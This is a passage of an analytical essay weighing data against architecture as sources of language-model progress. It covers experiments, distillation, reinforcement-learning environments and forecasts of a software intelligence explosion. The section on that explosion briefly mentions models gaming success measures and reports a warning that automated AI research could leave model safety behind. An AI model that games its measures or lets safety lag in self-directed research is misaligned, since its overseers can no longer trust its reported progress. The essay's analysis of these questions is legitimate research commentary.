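A factor's measured gain is the difference in performance between its worst and best versions in the experiment. Adding a worse starting point for one factor therefore raises its share of the total gain, even if the newest models stay the same. Patel and Han's grid begins in 2019, two years after the transformer appeared, so it leaves out the biggest architectural change of the past decade.

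Adding an LSTM would extend the grid back to 2017. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates from the original translation experiments that earlier architectures needed 20 to 50 times as much compute to match the transformer. On English–German, the best earlier system needed $7.7\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, while a small transformer did better with $3.3\times10^{18}$. On English–French, a larger transformer matched a system that had used about 50 times as much compute. Both earlier systems were ensembles, which take a lot of compute to get a good score, so these estimates may be too high. Ho and colleagues got a lower figure, 7.2 times, from published language models.

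Multiplying these by the 3.7-fold gain since GPT-2 gives the total gain from models in the extended grid. The table keeps the data gain at 12.0-fold and does not account for overlap.

| Transformer's gain over LSTMs | Total gain from models | Gain from data | Models' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the grid | 3.7 | 12.0 | 34% |
| 7.2 | 27 | 12.0 | 57% |
| 20 | 74 | 12.0 | 63% |
| 50 | 185 | 12.0 | 68% |

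Adding one row to the grid is enough to change the result from "mostly data" to "mostly models". Even a factor of 3.3, the low end of Ho and colleagues' confidence interval, would make the gain from models equal to the gain from data. The calculation is rough, since it combines gains in loss and translation quality with gains on multiple-choice tests, and nobody has trained LSTMs on these seven datasets. But the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted also favor models. Extended to an LSTM budget of $10^{19}$ FLOPs, they give a modern transformer an advantage of about 49 times, which is already four times the data gain.

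The result depends just as much on the range of datasets compared. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in compute efficiency, while DCLM, a heavily filtered dataset from 2024, gave a tenfold gain. If the grid had included only the older datasets, the recipes' gain of 3.7 would have been slightly larger than the gain from data. With a 2019 corpus much worse than OpenWebText, the gain from data would have exceeded the recipes' gain by more than it did.

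Patel and Han's result holds for small transformers with public recipes and public web data from 2019 to 2025. That is a sensible set for someone deciding how to improve a transformer, but the result can't support the broader claim that architecture has mattered less than data, because the grid leaves out the architectures that transformers replaced.

### What small models leave out

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research was unimportant. They think its main contribution was to make large amounts of compute usable, rather than to get more out of a fixed amount. They link to a later essay, Millidge's *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), which more generally describes the purpose of architecture research as removing bottlenecks that would otherwise stop a model from improving as it grows.

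One of Millidge's examples is QK-norm, which rescales the vectors that attention compares. Without it, the scores inside attention can grow until training becomes unstable, a problem that gets worse as models get larger. QK-norm has little effect on the loss of a small model but is vital for a large one, so a grid of small models would show almost no benefit from it. Mixture of experts is another example. By Millidge's figures, the largest models that use every weight on every token have hundreds of billions of weights, while the largest mixture-of-experts models have about 10 trillion.

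A compute-equivalent gain may not exist for improvements like these. If an old recipe stops improving beyond some budget, no amount of extra compute will let it match a new recipe that keeps improving. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain is then undefined, or informally infinite. An experiment at $10^{19}$ FLOPs, far below the budget of any large model, would still yield a small finite number.

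The gain from data could also change with scale. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to reread it dozens of times, which can be worse than reading a larger, messier collection once.

On the other hand, the small compute budget hides one of the main weaknesses of the 2019 data, its small size. At 20 training tokens per weight, $10^{19}$ FLOPs is enough to train a model with about 290 million weights on 6 billion tokens, which is less than one pass through OpenWebText. The 12.0 must therefore come mostly from the kind of text in the newer datasets, and hardly at all from their size. Training on 10 trillion tokens would require more than 1,000 passes through OpenWebText.

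The grid also covers only progress between 2019 and 2025, so its split may not apply to whatever has made loss fall faster since early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyze losses that OpenAI published for its own models, measured on held-out code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

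### Byrnes's estimates by category

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates each source of progress separately, mostly from published results. For the core learning algorithm, which includes architecture, optimizers and tokenizers, Byrnes credits the transformer with a very large gain and everything since 2018 with perhaps another factor of 10, or about 30% a year. Within that later gain, Byrnes attributes a factor of roughly 2 to 3 to mixture of experts, a factor of less than 1.5 to a group of small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and, as a guess, a factor of about 2 to newer techniques they didn't test.

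Byrnes treats several other kinds of progress separately. Forms of attention that need less compute made long inputs practical, which Byrnes considers very important but doesn't try to quantify. Engineering work that fits training to particular hardware can save a lot at first, but the savings are limited because no chip can be more than 100% busy. Better data improves benchmark scores by an amount Byrnes can't estimate in general. Methods such as reinforcement learning give models new abilities, which are hard to express as a compute saving.

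As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy says GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73. Byrnes suggests this roughly 600-fold fall in cost might be divided as follows.

| Source | Factor | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
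| Better learning algorithm | 5 | 25% |
| Engineering optimizations | 2.5 | 14% |

The shares again use logarithms. Leaving out hardware, data accounts for 45% of the remaining hundredfold gain and the learning algorithm for 35%.

The ranking matches Patel and Han's but only weakly supports it. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, a 30% annual improvement in computation per dollar. Byrnes chose the other three factors to bring the product to 600 and show that the story was plausible, and describes the post as quick work by a non-expert. Doubling the algorithm's factor to 10 and halving the data's to 4 would give the same product and reverse their order. The comparison also starts from GPT-2, so it too leaves out the transformer's advantage over LSTMs.

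A disagreement in the comments shows how hard it is to assign credit after the fact. One commenter cited Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, as an example of a large gain that needed no synthetic data. It reached the same HellaSwag scores as two model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. Either better techniques or better data could explain the tenfold gap, and telling which would require testing them in different combinations, as Patel and Han did.

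### Text written by a stronger model

All these estimates assume that data and model design are separate. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, shows why that is doubtful. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. By the usual accounting, that is a more than 30-fold gain in compute efficiency.

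The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. If training BERT takes 100 units of compute and training DistilBERT takes 3, someone who has to train both uses 103, more than for BERT alone. If 100 students share one teacher, each takes $100/100+3=4$ units, a 25-fold gain over training BERT. So most of the gain comes from reusing the teacher's training compute. As Epoch AI notes, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities, but doesn't by itself push beyond the best existing model.

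It is also unclear whether to credit the data or the architecture. The student's architecture may be the same as before, so a grid like Patel and Han's would attribute the whole improvement to data. But the quality of the text is limited by the teacher's abilities, which depend partly on the teacher's own architecture. The same problem appeared in Malach's theorem, where a very simple predictor can learn to do almost anything from text written by a system that can already do it.

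If someone trained the 2019 recipe on text generated by a 2026 transformer and got a large gain, it would be hard to attribute that gain to data alone, because the text depends on seven years of progress in models as well as data. Patel and Han avoided this difficulty by leaving synthetic data out of their study, and they say they don't know how far it can extend the supply of useful text. Their figure of 12.0 is therefore easier to interpret, but it omits a kind of data that laboratories now use widely.

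One commenter on Byrnes's post would count improvements from synthetic data as algorithmic, because better algorithms produce the text. The commenter's example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from games against itself. How to classify synthetic text depends on the purpose. It is data to a developer choosing what to train on next, but a historian who calls it data when explaining why models improved would leave out the contribution of the design of the model that generated it.

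### Reinforcement-learning environments

Reinforcement learning causes a deeper problem for attempts to separate data from model design. The model trains in an environment, which consists of tasks and a way to check the results, such as a programming exercise with automatic tests. The model attempts the tasks, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers buy environments much as they buy data, and Epoch AI includes them in the billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data.

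However, a model trained in an environment learns from its own attempts rather than from finished examples, so two models in the same environment learn from different text. An architecture that is worse at finding facts in long documents will solve fewer tasks that require this, and will have fewer successful attempts to learn from. In a grid with a row for each model and a column for each dataset, the data in each column would therefore change from row to row.

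Environments and training methods also depend on each other, as the same commenter observed. Suppose they raise a model's score by 20 points together but do nothing alone. Whichever is added second then gets credit for all 20 points. Averaging the two orders gives each 10 points, but that split is a convention rather than a measurement. Patel and Han's two gains overlapped, but each was large on its own, so at least their ranking was the same in either order.

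Reinforcement learning after pretraining can improve a model substantially. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A study limited to pretraining, such as Patel and Han's, can't assign any of that improvement to data or to model design.

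## Which version arguments about AI progress need

People usually quote Betker's post to support a conclusion about the future of AI. Five such conclusions are common. Most depend on a version of the claim that the evidence doesn't support or doesn't settle, and one doesn't depend on the claim at all.

### Forecasts that extrapolate training compute

Many forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability have these premises:

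1. Developers will keep increasing the compute they spend on training at about the recent rate.
2. The architecture in use will keep turning extra compute into lower loss, along the curve fitted so far.
3. Lower loss will bring the ability in question.

None of these premises compares two architectures. The forecast requires only that one architecture keep scaling, so the equal-compute version can be false without affecting it. A forecast about transformers stays the same even if LSTMs need hundreds of times as much compute, and if someone finds a better architecture, the ability arrives earlier than predicted.

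Two well-known statements that people cite against the importance of architecture are better evidence for the second premise. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, methods based on search and learning overtook methods that encoded what people knew about the problem. Sutton contrasts computation with human knowledge and mentions training sets only in passing. His advice to pick methods that keep improving with more compute also assumes that methods differ in how well they scale.

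Sutton's examples allow architecture some role. He says modern vision networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which developers build into the design. He also lists symmetries among the things developers should let the system discover. But in the force-field experiments, networks with built-in symmetry improved faster with compute than those without it, at least at the scales tested.

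The other statement comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who described a "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Amodei has held since 2017 that clever techniques matter little compared with about seven things: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two related to normalization and conditioning, which keep the network's numbers stable. Two of the seven concern data. The list doesn't name architecture, but normalization is partly an architectural choice, so the hypothesis covers only designs that train stably.

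Amodei thinks some architectures are more efficient than others. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, he wrote that AI companies regularly find improvements, including changes to the transformer, that cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. This fits the hypothesis if cleverness affects how fast progress goes but not whether it continues, and a compute forecast needs only the second claim.

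The evidence that scaling continues is good for pretraining loss, where the curves have held over many orders of magnitude of compute. The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning. Amodei reported similarly steady gains there, on math contests and a wide variety of other tasks, but Patel pointed out in the interview that nobody has published a comparable scaling law.

Forecasters also need an estimate of software progress, meaning better algorithms and data, because they multiply training compute by the compute-equivalent gain from this progress to get "effective compute". Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 estimate discussed earlier, reviewed the published estimates in an essay for Epoch AI. Including error bars, they range from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold gain per year. Ho's best guess is 10-fold per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

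That range matters a lot for forecasts. Suppose an ability takes 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run, and physical compute grows fourfold a year. Developers reach that level in 3.3 years if better software multiplies effective compute by a further 2 each year, in 1.9 years if it multiplies it by 10, and in 1.3 years if it multiplies it by 50. Ho gives the example of Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, whose original median date for AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability) was about 2050. Scott Alexander has argued that this date may have been over a decade too late because the model underestimated software progress.

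Forecasters can also go wrong by treating software progress as independent of compute. Byrnes points out that part of the measured software progress since 2018 may come only from larger compute budgets, which increase the transformer's advantage over LSTMs. That part would stop if compute stopped growing, so a forecaster who expects spending on compute to level off should also expect slower measured software progress.

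### Ruling out a jump from a new architecture

Some people conclude from the dataset claim that no new architecture could produce a sudden jump in ability. They rely on the equal-compute version, which says that well-tuned architectures reach about the same loss for the same compute, and they assume it will also hold for architectures nobody has tried.

The transformer is already a counterexample to the first premise. A defender can limit the claim to the years since 2018, when most changes to the transformer brought small gains, but a run of small gains says surprisingly little about what comes next. Suppose researchers have tested 40 designs without finding a jump, and each design has the same unknown chance $p$ of producing one. If all values of $p$ seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that the next 40 designs also include no jump is

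$$\frac{\int_0^1(1-p)^{80}\,dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^{40}\,dp}=\frac{41}{81}\approx 0.51.$$

Someone who started with the belief that jumps are rare would get a higher figure, but much of that confidence would come from the starting belief rather than from the tests. The calculation also treats the tested designs as a random sample, although most of them are close relatives of the transformer.

Byrnes accepts that gains within the current approach have been modest but still expects a jump. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes two schools of thought. One holds that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The other holds that there are always thousands of person-years of improvements left to make. Byrnes mostly agrees with the first, but makes an exception for a change of paradigm. Byrnes predicts that the next paradigm will "not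 rely on training data for its capabilities" and will need very little compute.

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that some learning algorithm can found and run a billion-dollar company without outside help, because people can. Byrnes believes that language models never will, which would make them "the wrong algorithm class". Byrnes thinks the human cortex runs a largely uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections and must be simple enough to fit in the genome. Byrnes calls this a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and guesses that an AI built on it could train from scratch on about one gaming graphics card. Today's curves relating compute to performance would not apply to such an AI, just as LSTM curves don't predict the performance of transformers.

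How strong the brain is as evidence depends on what evolution contributed. In the interview with Patel, Amodei acknowledged that models train on trillions of words and people hear far fewer. He suggested that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and a person's learning, because people inherit many of their expectations about the world while models start from random weights. If so, the brain's apparent efficiency partly reflects "data" that evolution already used.

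The size of the genome limits this reply. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or at most 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes, over 2,000 times as much. Evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained network's weights, but it could have passed on a good initial structure and good learning rules. Those are architecture and training method, so the comparison suggests that better ones exist. It doesn't show that they would run on a gaming graphics card, or that anyone will find them soon.

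One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, but gives examples of ideas that came years later than they could have, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproven when Byrnes wrote, despite a $1 million prize. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that AI has since solved another Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in 88 hours. This supports Byrnes's point that a solution can exist for a long time before anyone finds it, but weakens Byrnes's expectation that language models would be no more than useful tools in the search for a new paradigm.

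The history of the transformer also weakens the objection. Patel summarizes an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that the transformer could have been invented two years earlier, because many researchers had already found attention useful. If Douglas is right, researchers missed a large gain for two years.

A jump might still be less sudden than Byrnes expects. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that developers could probably combine a new paradigm with language models, which would smooth the transition. A simple idea can also take a lot of work to turn into a useful system. The commenter observed that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of research.

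Several prominent researchers now say that new designs are worth looking for. In September 2026 Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese company whose chief technology officer, Llion Jones, co-invented the transformer, announced a group to explore other paradigms. The company wrote that "it would be surprising if there were no more major breakthroughs left" and pointed to how little data animals need to generalize well. A month earlier, 机器之心's Chinese news report *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) described a similar change of direction by Jerry Tworek, once one of OpenAI's firmest believers in reinforcement learning. He had decided that reinforcement learning hadn't led to AGI and turned to next-generation architectures.

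These people are betting their own time and money on new designs, so their views aren't neutral, and neither are Amodei's. But Sakana AI points out that current systems work so well that the first version of a better paradigm may perform worse than they do. Researchers comparing the two at equal compute would then reject the better paradigm, so a new design can't always be ruled out because it lost such a test.

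### "Only data is missing"

A more optimistic argument holds that today's architectures are good enough to reach human-level ability at every kind of work, and that developers only need more of the right data. It has three premises:

1. Some setting of a large transformer's weights produces the desired behavior.
2. Training on enough suitable data finds such weights.
3. Developers can get that data at a price and speed they can afford.

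Universal approximation supports the first premise. The limit version covers the second if training succeeds. It is irrelevant to the third because it puts no bound on how long collecting "enough" data can take, even if that is a thousand years.

The limit version is also about the wrong kind of data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* separates data quantity (more examples of a kind developers already have), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (examples of knowledge and skills that the existing data lacks). The limit version concerns an unlimited quantity of data from one fixed distribution. But most of what people mean by missing data is coverage, such as records of how an experienced manager handles a year-long project, and more web text may never supply it.

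Whether the third premise is true depends mainly on how much training on one task improves performance on others. Suppose office work involves a million skills, and a training environment costs $10,000 to build. If each environment teaches only its own skill, covering them all costs $10 billion. If each also teaches 99 others, the cost is $100 million. An architecture that generalizes better needs fewer environments, so data and architecture are partly substitutes here. It is therefore often as accurate to say that only a more efficient learner is missing as to say that only data is missing.

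According to Amodei, language models trained on narrow collections of text, such as the fan fiction behind GPT-1, did poorly on other kinds of text. Generalization appeared with GPT-2, which trained on a broad scrape of the web. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change, and expects it to generalize broadly as training moves from math contests to code and then to many other tasks. On this view, developers build environments to get broad data and don't need one for every skill.

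Patel wasn't persuaded and asked why companies pay for environments that teach models to use particular programs if models can learn on the fly. Patel also paraphrased Sutton's objection that something with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and custom environments to learn Excel. So Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, apparently doesn't regard scaling language models as an application of it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar criticism in November 2025, telling Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

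In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and attributes most of their improvement to broader, better data and the compute used to produce it. Reinforcement learning fits this account because it uses compute to generate new examples. If Patel is right, the past few years show that developers can make up for inefficient learning with more data, but each new field may need its own data.

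Skeptics have underestimated that supply before. Dwarkesh Podcast's older essay *Will scaling work?* presents a skeptic's case that developers had 100,000 times less data than they needed, and that models couldn't generate their own because they couldn't reliably judge their work outside games like Go. Since then, reinforcement learning has supplied enough examples in mathematics for AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, though mathematics is a field where a computer can check the answer.

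Progress has therefore been more than fast enough to be practical where a computer can check results, but the evidence is weaker for other work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel observes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do the job of Patel's video editor. More data may fix this, but neither the limit version nor the success in mathematics shows how much data would be needed.

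### Data as a company's lasting advantage

Investors and commentators sometimes argue that AI companies' models will become alike, so only exclusive data will give a company a lasting advantage. The argument has four steps: (1) every company can copy a good architecture, (2) models trained on the same data then behave the same, (3) differences between products therefore come from data, and (4) rivals can't get the data. Step 2 is the equal-loss version, plus the assumption that the companies can all afford to reach the same loss. Step 3 is the comparative version, applied to commercial models.

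The two halves of the conclusion require conflicting conditions, since models become alike only if companies train on similar data, and data gives an advantage only if companies train on different data. Each condition can hold for a different part of the training data, for example if everyone uses much the same web text but some companies also have exclusive records of expert work. The argument then implies that products will be similar in general knowledge and different in the skills learned from the exclusive data.

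The best evidence for the comparative version is that, in small transformers, better data brought a 12.0-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. That comparison used public datasets, so it doesn't measure the value of exclusive ones. The equal-loss version is less well supported, because models with similar losses can differ greatly in how well they retrieve information from a long prompt. A company could therefore gain an advantage from its architecture if its rivals have saved money on attention, though they could copy the design if they learned what it was.

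Neither version shows that a data advantage lasts. If a model's behavior depends mostly on its dataset, a rival should be able to copy that behavior by collecting the model's answers and training on them, which is called distillation. Ho's essay for Epoch AI mentions distillation as one reason the Chinese company DeepSeek could get close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. Distillation is less helpful for moving ahead.

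Fast software progress also shortens any lead. Suppose exclusive data gives a company a tenfold compute-equivalent gain. If rivals' software improves tenfold a year, as in Ho's best guess, they catch up in a year. At threefold a year, they need 2.1 years. To keep its lead, the company has to keep finding new data at the same pace, so its advantage lies in organization and money as much as in data.

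Compute may be a more durable advantage. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel in August 2026 that about a third of the computing capacity coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies with more compute also benefit more from designs whose advantage grows with scale, even when everyone knows those designs. So two companies with the same architecture and data could still have very different models. The step from "architectures are easy to copy" to "only data is left" leaves out compute.

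### A software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software produces more or smarter AI researchers, and these improve the software further, all without much new hardware. The argument that one will happen needs three premises:

1. AI systems can take over most AI research.
2. More research effort brings enough software progress to keep the loop accelerating.
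3. That progress doesn't depend on ever larger training runs.

Researchers often express the second premise with a number $r$, the returns to software research. If doubling the total research effort to date multiplies compute efficiency by $2^r$, then $r=1$ means that efficiency doubles too. In the simplest model, all researchers are AIs running on fixed hardware, so the pace of research is proportional to efficiency. With $R$ for total effort to date and $k$ for a constant,

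$$\frac{dR}{dt}=k\,R^{\,r}.$$

Each doubling of $R$ then takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 1.5, each takes 0.71 times as long, and the growth rate keeps rising until progress reaches some limit that the model leaves out. If $r$ is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long, and the growth rate falls. Published estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1.

In an Epoch AI essay, Ho makes two corrections to these estimates, in opposite directions. The first, from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is that some estimates assume software improves only 3-fold a year. If the true rate is 10-fold, the same research effort produced more progress, and an $r$ of 1 becomes about 2.1, since $\ln 10/\ln 3\approx 2.1$.

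The second correction is for compute. Ho cites Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. The total gain from LSTMs to modern transformers, extrapolated to $10^{23}$ FLOPs, is over 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the transformer itself and from the better balance between model size and data that developers adopted with Chinchilla. Developers got much of that gain by training larger models, so crediting all of it to research effort makes $r$ too high. If more than about half of past progress, measured in logarithms, depended on growing compute, the corrected value of 2.1 falls back below 1.

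So the compute bottleneck exists only if the equal-compute version is false in a particular way, with some designs' advantage growing as compute grows. But the argument for a bottleneck also requires something close to the equal-compute version to hold in the future, because automated researchers could escape the bottleneck by finding designs that are far better at today's budgets. Ho thinks such designs are probably hard to find, and asks "otherwise, why haven't we found these innovations already?" Byrnes tries to answer the same objection, which is no stronger here. Ho accepts that theory can't rule such designs out.

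If data explains most software progress, the bottleneck may matter less. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale does. Ho suggests that an explosion could perhaps happen "just by building better RL environments", although improvements in data might also depend on scale.

Automation could also speed up work on data. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in pretraining data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error, training models on different selections of text and keeping whatever worked best. Patel later added that the main improvements were better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in any other field. Evidence for the comparative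 version is therefore not evidence against an explosion, though people often use "it's mostly data" as a reason to expect slower progress.

Filtering a fixed stock of text can improve it only so far. The trials also take compute, and results from small ones can mislead. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many software innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If that applies to data as well, automated researchers would need large training runs to identify the best data, and compute would again be a bottleneck.

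Automated data work also needs a measure of success. Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the difficulty in building AGI is in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures exist, such as loss on held-out text, how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. Loss on held-out text suits research on architecture better than research on data, for the same reason that Patel and Han couldn't use loss to compare their own datasets.

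*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a review of their debate, leans toward Greenblatt's view that AI could drive its own rapid improvement, but warns that automated research would by default concentrate on measurable tasks. Progress on those tasks could then be very fast while other abilities, and the safety of the models, fall behind.

The optimists' scenario relies on both new data and a better learning algorithm, which would be an improvement in architecture or training method. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the scenario as starting when AI becomes good enough to automate its own research. Within months, AI generates synthetic data and environments for the next generation, then develops a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. If it develops that algorithm, data bottlenecks mostly disappear. Otherwise, its self-improvement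 depends on how quickly it can produce useful data for each new field. Forethought takes a position in between and expects data bottlenecks to slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one.

There is already evidence that AI speeds up AI research. Patel's November essay cites the evaluation group METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. This supports the first premise, but a twofold speedup doesn't show whether $r$ is above 1. Anthropic can also use growing amounts of compute, so the result doesn't show what would happen if compute were fixed.

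Informed people still disagree, though less than they used to. Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Ho doubts that an explosion will happen, but gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year. Ho's evidence on the effect of scale comes from experiments that are too small to settle the question.

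### The five arguments compared

| Argument | Version it needs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating compute predicts future ability | None, but the architecture in use must keep scaling | Good for pretraining loss, thinner for reinforcement learning |
| No new architecture could produce a jump | Equal-compute, including designs nobody has tried | Insufficient, and the transformer is a past counterexample |
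| Current architectures suffice and only data is missing | Limit, plus a feasible rate of improvement | Good where computers can check results, unsettled elsewhere |
| Companies' models converge and data is the lasting advantage | Equal-loss and comparative | Equal-loss fails for some skills; comparative has support among small transformers; little shows that the advantage lasts |
| Automated research will cause a software intelligence explosion | Through architecture, equal-compute must be false at fixed budgets; through data, comparative must hold and AI must be able to automate data work | Unsettled, because the key experiments are small and estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1 |
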